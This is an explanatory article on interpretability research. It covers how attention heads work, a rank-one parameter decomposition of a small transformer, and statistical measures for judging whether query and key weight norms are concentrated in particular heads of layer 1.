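# Concentration of query and key weight norms in the attention heads of layer 1, and what it shows about specialised circuits

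## Attention heads, weight norms and circuits

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, processes text in a series of layers. Its attention layers carry information from one word to another, and each has several attention heads that work in parallel on the same input. Each head multiplies its input by weights, which are numbers learned in training, and some heads can end up with far larger weights than others in the same layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reconstruct a trained network's computations from its internal parts, can investigate whether that difference in size indicates a difference in function.

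Much of the evidence comes from a small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and then decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The model has 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer.

### One token through an attention layer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, which in this model is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers have added.

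In "The dog barked", an attention head multiplies the vector x of the token "barked" by a query matrix W_Q to get a query, q = W_Q x, which has 128 entries in this model. It also multiplies the vectors of "The", "dog" and "barked" itself by a key matrix W_K to get one key per token. Each token's attention score is the dot product of the query with that token's key, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The standard formula, given in *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), also divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the query, here √128 or about 11.3.

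The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. Scores of 0 for "The", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "barked" become weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Later tokens get no weight, since the model's task is to predict them.

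A third matrix, W_V, turns each token's vector into a value, again with 128 entries. The head averages the values using the attention weights, so two thirds of the average comes from "dog". A fourth matrix, W_O, converts this average back into 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream at "barked". That position now holds some information about "dog".

### Heads as blocks of a larger matrix

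All six heads of a layer go through these steps at once, each with its own weights. For speed, software usually stores the six query matrices as one. In this model, a layer's full W_Q has 768 rows and 768 columns. The top 128 rows are the first head's query matrix, the next 128 are the second head's, and so on. W_K and W_V have the same layout, while in W_O each head has a block of columns. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the stacked results of all heads by the full W_O gives the same answer as multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the outputs. Splitting a layer into heads is therefore exact, and one can measure how much of the layer's query or key weight lies in each head's block.

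The usual measure of a block's size is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (4, 2), the squares are 1, 4, 16 and 4, which sum to 25, so the norm is 5. Squared norms add up across blocks, which makes them convenient for comparing heads. If each row of this matrix were a head with a single dimension, the first would account for 5 of the 25 and the second for 20.

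For inputs of length 1 that point in random directions, the average squared length of the output is the matrix's squared norm divided by its number of columns. The first tiny head would thus produce queries with an average squared length of 2.5, and the second 10. Inputs in a real model do not point in random directions, however. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weights contribute nothing on a given text, however large they are, if they act on directions at right angles to the vectors that text produces.

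### The QK and OV circuits

A head's query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product, W_QᵀW_K. If x is the vector of the attending token and y that of an earlier one, the score before scaling is (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the product as a single object, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, both products are 768-by-768 matrices, but their rank is at most 128 because both map through the head's 128 dimensions.

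Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to save every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In a model that has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens that depends only on the OV circuits. The norms of W_Q and W_K matter only in the first run, when the patterns are computed. A head could have very large query and key weights but an OV circuit that writes almost nothing.

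Researchers also use "circuit" more broadly, for any set of weights that carries out a function together, often across several layers.

### What RMSNorm and RoPE do

Two further operations affect how one reads a query or key norm. The first is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a version of an older normalisation step that takes less computation. Before a token's vector reaches the attention weights, the model divides it by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiplies each dimension by a learned number, the gain. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Apart from the effect of the gains, RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere, as *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*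 (2025) describes. A token therefore doesn't get a longer query merely because its residual stream has grown large. The query's length depends on the vector's direction, the gains and the weights, which makes the size of the weights more reasonable to examine than it would be without RMSNorm.

The second operation is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which *Translution* (2025) credits to the RoFormer paper by Su and colleagues. A plain dot product between a query and a key does not depend on how far apart the two tokens are. RoPE adds this dependence by grouping the dimensions of each head into pairs, treating each pair as a point in a plane, and rotating the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. Different pairs rotate at different rates, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The score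 then depends on the two positions only through their difference. Suppose a query and a key both equal (1, 0) in some pair before rotation. That pair contributes 1 to the dot product at distance zero, 0 at a distance where the relative rotation is 90 degrees, and -1 where it is 180 degrees.

RoPE rotates query vectors without changing their length, so a head's query norm is the same with or without it. The norm gives no information about how far away the head attends.

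### Why layer 1 is the second layer

Bushnaq and colleagues number both layers and heads from zero. Their four layers are layers 0, 1, 2 and 3, so layer 1 is the second layer, and L1H3 is the fourth head in that layer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, instead number their two layers 1 and 2. Elhage and colleagues refer to the same head as both a "first layer head" and a "layer 0 head".

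The vector that reaches the attention heads of layer 0 at each position reflects only the token there. In a model with RoPE, these heads can therefore match a query with a key based only on the two tokens and the distance between them. The layer 0 heads then add information from other positions to the residual stream, so a query or key in layer 1 can also depend on a token's context.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

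Previous-token heads and induction heads are the standard examples of specialised heads. A previous-token head attends mostly to the token immediately before the current one. L1H1 is such a head in the model of Bushnaq and colleagues. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token.

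Previous-token heads and induction heads work as a pair. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and, a sentence later, "Aunt" again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and writes that information into the residual stream at "Sally". An induction head in a later layer computes its keys from the residual stream, so its key at "Sally" contains something like "the token before this one was Aunt". The query at the second "Aunt" matches that key, so the induction head attends to "Sally" and its OV circuit copies the name. Muşat and colleagues observe that this would fail with a single layer, because "Sally" and the second "Aunt" start out with no information in common.

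Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for a link in which one head's output feeds a later head's keys. To measure it, they multiplied the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix, then divided the Frobenius norm of the product by the norm of each matrix. Dividing cancels the size of both heads, so the ratio reflects how well they align. A software bug distorted the original figures. The corrected figures still show the link to the previous-token head, and also show one from two of the induction heads to a head that attends to the last several tokens.

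*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one at its previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the model's score for that token (copying). The tokens are random so that ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help predict them. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small models, the models lost much of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

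Later work has also intervened on larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a synthetic prediction task, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest model's performance dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the "Aunt Sally" case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found a looser form of the mechanism, in which the heads responsible matched on names in general and on names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers expect the same heads to play other roles on other text.

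### From the size of a head to its function

None of these heads owes its label to a norm. Researchers identified them by where they attend, by what they copy and by what happens when they are missing. To go from a large norm to a specialised function takes a separate inference, in four steps:

1. Some heads hold more of the layer's query and key norm than chance would give them. Six heads never come out exactly equal, so this step needs a baseline for how unequal they would be anyway.
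2. A large norm means a large effect on attention. Larger weights allow larger scores, but the scores also depend on how queries and keys line up, and softmax responds only to differences between scores.
3. The effect on attention matters for the model's output. Elhage and colleagues found that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting place when nothing in the text matches. The values at those tokens are small, so a great deal of attention moves very little information.
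4. The effect is a single function, and it belongs to that head. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from one line break to the previous one, between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and between the pieces of long words. The opposite can happen as well, when several heads carry out one function jointly.

It would be convenient if all four held, because a few lines of code can compute the norms for every head without any text or running the model. Norms also don't depend on the choice of prompts. Behavioural methods do, which is a problem because Luger and colleagues report that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

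Muşat and colleagues show that weights alone can sometimes reveal what an attention head does. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and a vocabulary of 32 tokens at 32 positions. They then passed the position vectors through the first layer's query and key matrices to get a table of the score that each position gives to every other. The large entries lie just off the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before it, which makes this a previous-token head. But the model is tiny, and identifying the head depends on the pattern of the entries, which is lost when a norm reduces the table to one number.

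Bushnaq and colleagues cautiously use norms as evidence of location. They split the layer-1 query matrix into rank-one components, one of which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". This component's norm is largest in L1H3 and second largest in L1H5, which they take as support for placing it in those two heads. They had already compared it with the layer's key components and found its strongest interactions in the same two heads.

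## Splitting query and key matrices into rank-one components

The verb component from layer 1 is only one of the query components in L1H3, and it also has weight in L1H5. A head's whole block of weights can therefore be both too large and too small a unit for describing a component.

A block's norm combines the weights for all of the head's functions, so it doesn't show how many functions the head has. Suppose one head's query block serves a single function and has a norm of 5. Another head's query block serves two unrelated functions, whose weights have norms of 3 and 4 and are at right angles to each other. The squared norms add up (9 + 16 = 25), so this block also has a norm of 5. L1H1 may have several functions. It is the model's clearest previous-token head, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token.

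The opposite problem arises when several heads share one function. Other heads in layer 1 also attend substantially to the previous token. Treating each head as a unit then means either counting several partial previous-token heads or picking the strongest and ignoring the rest.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split each weight matrix without regard to heads, then checked which heads each piece fell in. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition and abbreviate it VPD, because APD already stood for their earlier attribution-based parameter decomposition. APD (2025) introduced the idea of splitting a network into parts that sum to its weights, with only a few parts needed on any one input. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition or SPD (2025), used rank-one pieces, which take less compute, and tested them by removing pieces at random, a process that Goodfire's *Towards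 Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares to a game of Jenga. The developers tried both methods mainly on toy models. Other researchers used the approach to recover induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task, and applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small.

### A matrix as a sum of outer products

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in U times the j-th number in V. Every row is a multiple of V, so the matrix has rank one. When the model applies this term to a token's vector x, it calculates the dot product V·x, which is a single number, and outputs U multiplied by that number. V is the component's read direction and U its write direction. (Bushnaq and colleagues call these pieces subcomponents. They reserve "component" for groups of pieces from one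 or more matrices, which they seldom use.)

Δ is the remainder, meaning whatever the other terms leave out, so the equation always holds exactly. Training keeps Δ small.

Singular value decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, but it derives them from the matrix alone and makes them orthogonal to one another. VPD selects terms by their effect on the model's output and doesn't require them to be orthogonal, so it can use more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 512 components for each query and key matrix and 1,024 for each value and output matrix, all 768 by 768.

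### The norm of a component in one head

Since each head owns 128 rows of the full query matrix, the 768 numbers in U fall into six slices, one per head. V does not divide in this way, because every head reads the same residual stream. The part of a component that lies in head h is UʰVᵀ, where Uʰ is the slice for that head. Its squared norm is the sum of (uᵢvⱼ)² over the head's rows i and all columns j. This equals the sum of the uᵢ² times the sum of the vⱼ², so

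‖UʰVᵀ‖ = ‖Uʰ‖ · ‖V‖

For example, suppose a small model has two heads of two dimensions each and a three-dimensional residual stream, and one component has V = (1, 2, 2), with length 3, and U = (3, 4, 0, 1). The first head's slice of U is (3, 4), with length 5, and the second head's is (0, 1), with length 1. Multiplying each slice's length by the length of V gives the component a norm of 15 in the first head and 3 in the second.

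On every token, the component adds a vector five times as long to the first head's query as to the other's. If V·x is 2, the lengths are 10 and 2, and if V·x is 0.1, they are 0.5 and 0.1. This makes a component's norms easier to interpret than a whole head's, which can be used to predict the length of a query only for inputs that point in random directions.

The factor ‖V‖ is necessary because doubling U and halving V doubles ‖Uʰ‖ but leaves the component unchanged, so ‖Uʰ‖ alone isn't comparable between components.

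The norms of the components within a head generally don't add up to the norm of the head's block, and neither do their squares. If two components are identical within a head and each has a norm of 3 there, their sum has a squared norm of 36, while their individual squared norms add up to 18. If they are exact opposites, their sum is zero. The norms therefore show how a single component is divided among heads, but not what fraction of a head's block it makes up.

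Key and value matrices work the same way as query matrices. In the output matrix, each head has its own columns, so V divides into head slices instead of U, and all heads share U.

### Causal importance and masks

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few terms on each token. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, where the method's lead developers work, gives the example of weights that encode Paris being the capital of France. Removing those weights should not harm the model's predictions on a prompt that doesn't call for this fact.

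A second neural network estimates which components the model needs. It takes in the vectors that enter all 24 decomposed matrices and gives every component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means the component can be removed at that token, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and a value of 1 means it can't. The second network is a transformer with eight layers and, going by its listed dimensions, roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. Unlike the language model, it can also use later tokens in the text.

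VPD trains the components and the importance network together. At each training step it multiplies components by masks and runs the language model with the altered weights. The mask is

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always gets a mask of 1 and stays intact. With g = 0 the mask equals r, so the component can shrink by any amount or vanish. With g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.65. The masks differ from token to token, so in effect the model uses different weight matrices at different positions.

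For random masks, VPD draws r uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts r to push the output as far as possible from the original model's. The optimiser takes three steps per training step and carries its values over to the next batch, because a full search each time would take too much compute.

The masks test many combinations because removing all the supposedly unimportant components at once can hide their individual effects. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both does not, so VPD has to count both as important.

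Bushnaq and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a decomposition has one made-up component per training example, built to reproduce the model's output on that example alone. This decomposition would be only a lookup table, but it would pass the easy test perfectly. It would fail when components are only partly removed, because the components for other examples would stay partly active and distort the output.

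### The five loss terms

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms. The two reconstruction terms use the KL divergence to measure how much the original and altered models' probability distributions for the next token differ. It is 0 when the distributions are identical.

| Loss term | What it measures | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | Importances that hold up on average | 0.5 |
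| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under adversarial masks | Importances that hold up in bad cases | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Sum of gᵖ over components, averaged over tokens | Few important components per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with each component weighted by the logarithm of its total use in the batch | Separate components for functions used on different tokens | 0.0001 |
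| Remainder size | Average squared entry of Δ | Components that account for nearly all the weights | 10,000,000 |

The weights on the loss terms differ widely because the terms are on very different scales. At the end of training, the average squared entry of the remainder was 0.0000024, but after weighting it made up about 24 of the total loss of 24.6.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum when p is 2 but about 0.4 when p is 0.4, while a full importance of 1 contributes 1 in both cases. Slight importances therefore add much more to the sum, relative to full ones, as training goes on, which encourages the importance network to output exact zeros.

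Two unrelated functions used on different tokens can sometimes fit into a single rank-one matrix. The importance term gives no incentive to separate them, but the frequency term does. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, the size used here, a component with importance 1 on half the tokens incurs a frequency penalty of about 0.5 × 14 = 7, since the base-2 logarithm of 16,384 is 14. Two components that each have importance 1 on a quarter of the tokens incur a total of 2 × 0.25 × 13 = 6.5, so splitting slightly reduces the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by experiment and are not confident that it is the best choice.

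### How the losses treat heads

None of the five terms refers to head boundaries, so they don't directly favour a component with all its weight in L1H3 over one spread across six heads. Each head applies its own softmax, so the division into heads does affect the losses, but only through the model's output.

The losses can even favour spreading a component across heads. Suppose two heads both form a query when they encounter a verb, one to find the verb's subject and the other to find the last comma, and both read the same direction V. Two components, each confined to one head, could produce these queries. A single component with both heads' slices filled gives exactly the same weights, and the importance term then penalises one component instead of two on every verb. VPD would therefore merge the two components, although the heads have different functions.

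A component that spans several heads is therefore weak evidence that the heads share a function, as Bushnaq and colleagues also say. Concentration is somewhat more informative. If a component's weight lies almost entirely in one head even though the decomposition favours merging heads, the other heads probably make little use of that read direction on those tokens.

### The decomposed model

The four-layer language model uses RoPE and has about 28 million parameters outside its token embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text, for 100,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. They used a weight decay of 0.1, which steadily shrinks weights during training unless fitting the data keeps them large. They then decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers, but not the embeddings. The decomposition used no weight decay.

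The decomposition started with 38,912 components. By the end, about 10,000 were "alive", meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one in a million. The model uses an average of 205 of these per token, or 2.1%.

| Layer | Components at the start | Alive | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

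Layer 1 has by far the fewest alive components and uses the fewest per token, so it is the easiest layer to examine in full. It may also be unusual for the same reason.

The remaining components may be nonzero, because the remainder term requires all components to sum to the original matrix, including its weights that rarely affect the output. No term penalises an unimportant component for being large, so some of a head's query or key norm may lie in components that the model rarely uses.

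The number of alive components does not seem to depend on how many the researchers allow. They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many components, and each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 alive, using a slightly different definition of "alive". They ran the same check on transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer using many rarely active units. The number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, as narrower units replaced general ones.

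Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether components respond to coherent kinds of text by giving a language model several passages on which a component was important and one on which it was not, then asking it to pick out the odd one. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD components scored about as well as the units of conventionally trained transcoders. A language model also wrote the short label for each component, and these labels can be wrong. The researchers point out that the labelling missed that two layer-1 query components respond to the tokens just after the start of a text.

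### How well the components reproduce the model

The original model has a loss of 2.71 on text held out from training. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the loss rises when they discard the remainder and apply different masks. They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Compute recovered |
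|---|---|---|
| All components, intact | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Components under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each component multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The damage looks worse in percentages than in losses, because a model improves quickly at first and very slowly later. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the percentage by almost 18 points. Still, when only the components marked as important remain, the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The components marked as unimportant must make many small contributions that together matter. For comparison, the researchers cite a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a model's internal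 vectors through a few active units) that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, although comparisons between models are rough.

The decomposition is less robust to a stronger adversary. An optimiser starts afresh and chooses one set of masks for a batch of 128 sequences, again without touching components of full importance. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting every weight matrix to zero gives a divergence of about 67, so the longest search reaches more than half that value.

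Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. A network may store more circuits than it has neurons, in which case the inactive circuits add a little noise that mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove the inactive circuits with negative noise and keep those with positive noise, which would change the output even though none of them was in use. To make this harder, they use the same masks across a batch. They have no firm answer for how much robustness is enough, but they think much more is possible than they achieved.

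Editing the model is a more practical test. Bushnaq and colleagues took a component in layer 2 that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", which made the model predict surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, which Goodfire also acknowledges. The researchers say they picked a favourable case. Still, the edit shows that changing one component can have the effect its label suggests.

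### Whether another run finds the same components

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the decomposition with five random seeds, which give the components different starting values. They found each component's closest match in another run by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The matches averaged 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one matrices, the average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training.

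These figures are well above chance but far below a perfect match. The figure for whole matrices is low partly because the similarity of two outer products is the similarity of their U vectors times that of their V vectors. Transcoders trained on the model's final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, slightly worse than VPD's read and write directions. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer separately, scored 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers are unsure how much the result matters, since a network might have many equally valid decompositions.

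For measuring norms, the variation between seeds matters more than the loss figures, because a component's norms depend partly on the decomposition run that produced it, while the norm of a head's whole block is fixed once the model is trained. Average similarity does not show whether a component's weight is divided among heads in the same way from run to run. Checking this would require comparing the head slices of matched components.

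The losses do not fully determine how a matrix is split into components if two of those components have an importance of 1 on every token. Their masks are then always 1, so only their sum affects the output. Replacing them with another pair that has the same sum but spreads its weight differently over the heads would leave every loss term unchanged. The largest query component and the largest key component in layer 1 are both in almost constant use, but they belong to different matrices, so this exchange cannot occur between them.

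The method's developers produced all the reliability figures, mostly for this one small model. They have published their code and the trained decomposition, so others can compare head slices across seeds or subtract a component UVᵀ from the original weights W and measure the effect. Subtracting a component is informative even if the decomposition is not unique, because it is a well-defined change to the real model.

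## Measuring how a norm is spread across heads

In a layer with six heads, a component has one norm per head, and so does a full query or key matrix. Whether those six norms count as concentrated depends on the summary statistic and on how uneven they would be by chance.

### Four measures of concentration

A head's norm share is its squared norm divided by the squared norm of the whole matrix:

sₕ = ‖Wʰ‖² / ‖W‖²

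The heads' squared norms add up to the total squared norm, so the shares sum to 1. For a single component, the length of V cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving ‖Uʰ‖² / ‖U‖², so the component's shares depend only on its write direction.

The simplest summary is the largest norm share. With six heads, it ranges from 1/6, when the shares are equal, to 1, when one head has the entire norm. It does not measure how the rest is split among the other heads.

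The effective number of heads is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_H²)

If k heads hold equal shares and the others hold nothing, N equals k. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, and political scientists use it to count parties. Heads with small shares barely affect N, since a share of 0.03 adds only 0.0009 to the sum of squared shares.

Entropy is −(s₁ ln s₁ + … + s_H ln s_H), where a share of zero contributes nothing. It is 0 when one head has the entire share and ln H when all H heads have equal shares. Raising e to the entropy gives another effective number of heads, between 1 and H. Heads with small shares matter more here, because a share of 0.03 adds about 0.105 to the entropy.

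The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, is half the average difference between two heads' shares, divided by the average share. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give an equivalent formula. With the shares sorted from the smallest, s₍₁₎, to the largest, s₍H₎,

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ s₍ₖ₎ (H − k + ½) / H

For six heads, G runs from 0 when all are equal to 5/6 when one holds everything.

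### Squared or unsquared norms

Suppose six heads have squared-norm shares of 0.70, 0.15, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. The squares of these shares add up to 0.5184, so the effective number of heads is 1/0.5184, or about 1.9.

One could instead calculate shares from the norms themselves. The norms are proportional to the square roots of the squared-norm shares, which are 0.84, 0.39, 0.22, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17 and sum to 1.99. Dividing by that sum gives shares of 0.42, 0.19, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09, and the effective number rises to about 4.0.

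| Measure | From squared norms | From unsquared norms | Six equal heads | One head holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Effective number of heads | 1.93 | 3.98 | 6 | 1 |
| Entropy | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.79 | 0 |
| e to the entropy | 2.78 | 4.87 | 6 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 |

"About two heads" and "about four heads" can thus describe the same weights, so anyone reporting a concentration figure needs to say whether it uses squared or unsquared norms. Squared norms have the advantage that the heads' values add up to the squared norm of all the heads together. Unsquared norms match the lengths of the vectors that a component adds to the heads' queries. Here the first head's vector is 2.2 times as long as the second's, although the ratio of their squared norms is 4.7.

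The choice also affects how plots look. Bushnaq and colleagues label their map of layer-1 components as showing "the norm of the weights". If these norms are unsquared, as the wording suggests, they look more evenly spread across components than squared norms would. In the example above, the smallest heads have 21% of the largest head's norm but only 4% of its squared norm. With six heads, it is safest to print all six shares.

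### When the measures disagree

The largest share and the effective number are nearly interchangeable when one head has most of the norm. With six heads and a largest share of 0.70, the effective number must be between 1.7 and 2.0, whereas a largest share of 0.30 allows anything from 3.6 to 5.3.

Different measures can also rank the same two components in opposite orders. Suppose component A has a share of 0.60 in one head and 0.08 in each of the other five, while component B has shares of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 in three heads and zero in the other three.

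| Measure | Component A | Component B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| Effective number of heads | 2.55 | 2.78 | A |
| e to the entropy | 3.73 | 2.87 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.57 | B |

One head has clearly the largest share of A's norm, while half of the heads have none of B's. The largest share and the effective number of heads are better measures of whether a component belongs mainly to one head. Entropy and the Gini coefficient give more weight to heads that hold almost nothing.

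Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six requirements, most of which economists had first proposed for inequality of wealth. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. One requirement is that duplicating the whole population should not change the measure. The effective number of heads fails this because it doubles when every head is duplicated, so comparing a 6-head layer with a 12-head layer requires dividing it by the number of heads. Another requirement is that adding members with no wealth should increase inequality. Adding four heads with zero norm to two equal heads leaves the effective number at 2 but raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.67.

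The sum of squared shares is one of the fifteen measures, listed as kurtosis, and it fails the more basic requirement that moving a small amount from a larger value to a smaller one should reduce concentration. Hurley and Rickard start with values of 0.3, 1 and 2 and move 0.01 from the middle one to the smallest. If these values are norms, the effective number falls from 1.523 to 1.518, which wrongly indicates more concentration. This happens because the transfer lowers the total squared norm and so raises the largest head's share of it. Transferring squared norm instead keeps the total fixed and avoids the problem.

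Their table also marks entropy as failing all six requirements, including the requirement that multiplying every value by the same number should not change the measure. This appears to conflict with their formula for entropy, which depends only on shares. They also don't reverse the sign of entropy, so it falls as concentration rises, while their requirements assume a measure that rises with concentration.

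### What a random direction would show

Even a component unrelated to the heads would not have exactly equal shares. A simple model of chance is a write direction equally likely to point anywhere in 768 dimensions. Drawing 768 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution gives a vector with such a direction, and the vector's length doesn't affect the shares.

Let X be the sum of the 128 squares that fall in one head and Y the sum of the other 640, so the head's share is X / (X + Y). X follows a gamma distribution with shape 64 (half of 128), and Y follows one with shape 320 and the same scale. A ratio of this form follows a beta distribution, here Beta(64, 320). For Beta(a, b), the mean is a / (a + b), which gives 64/384 = 1/6. The variance is

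ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)] = (1/6 × 5/6) / 385 ≈ 0.00036

and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.019.

About 95% of random directions therefore have a share between 0.13 and 0.20 in any given head. A share of 0.25 is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a random direction has a share at least that large in a given head about 4 times in 100,000. Even among the 600 shares of 100 components across six heads, one would expect only about 0.02 that large by chance. The largest of a random direction's six shares averages about 0.19, so a component's largest share should be compared with 0.19 rather than 1/6. The effective number of heads for a random direction is about 5.9.

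The same distribution shows that a nonzero norm means little, because even a random direction has some norm in every head. A share below 0.10 is about as rare as one above 0.25, so a component with 3% of its squared norm in a head has much less there than chance would give. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that most query and key components in layer 1 have nonzero norm in every head and call this weak evidence of computation across heads. Against this baseline, nonzero norms alone are hardly evidence at all. The smaller shares matter only if they are large enough to have an effect. Hurley and Rickard similarly object to counting nonzero entries because the count treats a negligible value like a large one, which makes it useless when there is noise.

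Bushnaq and colleagues derive a chance value of about 0.143 for the overlap between the spaces that two heads' OV circuits read from or write to, and confirm it with 1,000 pairs of random matrices. This value is close to 1/6, but it does not apply to norm shares because it was calculated for a different measure.

The baseline for whole matrices is much narrower. If all 589,824 entries of a query matrix were independent draws from one normal distribution, each head's share would have a standard deviation of about 0.0007, and a share of 0.18 would be 19 standard deviations above the mean. Almost any trained layer would differ from this baseline, so the difference shows only that training left the heads unequal.

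### When some heads are larger overall

A component may have a large share in one head just because that head has larger weights overall. Suppose one head's query block holds 0.30 of the layer's squared norm and the other five hold 0.14 each. If a component has a share of 0.33 in the large head, that share is 8.6 standard deviations above the mean for a random direction.

A second baseline also draws the entries of U at random, but gives the entries in each head a variance proportional to that head's share of the layer. The expected share in the large head is then close to 0.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.029. The component's share is only one standard deviation above this mean, so it is concentrated in the large head about as much as the layer's weights are in general.

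This version still treats the 128 dimensions within a head as independent. One can avoid that assumption by passing random input vectors through the real query matrix and recording how each query's squared length divides among the heads. The average squared lengths are still proportional to the heads' squared norms, but their spread across inputs now reflects the actual weights. If a head has a few dominant directions, its squared length varies more from one input to the next, so a moderately high share is less surprising.

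Both versions have a circularity problem, because the baseline is calculated from a matrix that includes the component being tested. If a very large component is mostly in one head, it also makes that head's block large, so its concentration looks unremarkable against the baseline. Subtracting the component from the matrix before calculating the baseline avoids this.

### One component, a whole layer, or many components

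"The query norm is concentrated in L1H3" could mean that a particular component has most of its query norm in that head, that the layer's whole query matrix does, or that many components each have their largest share there. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

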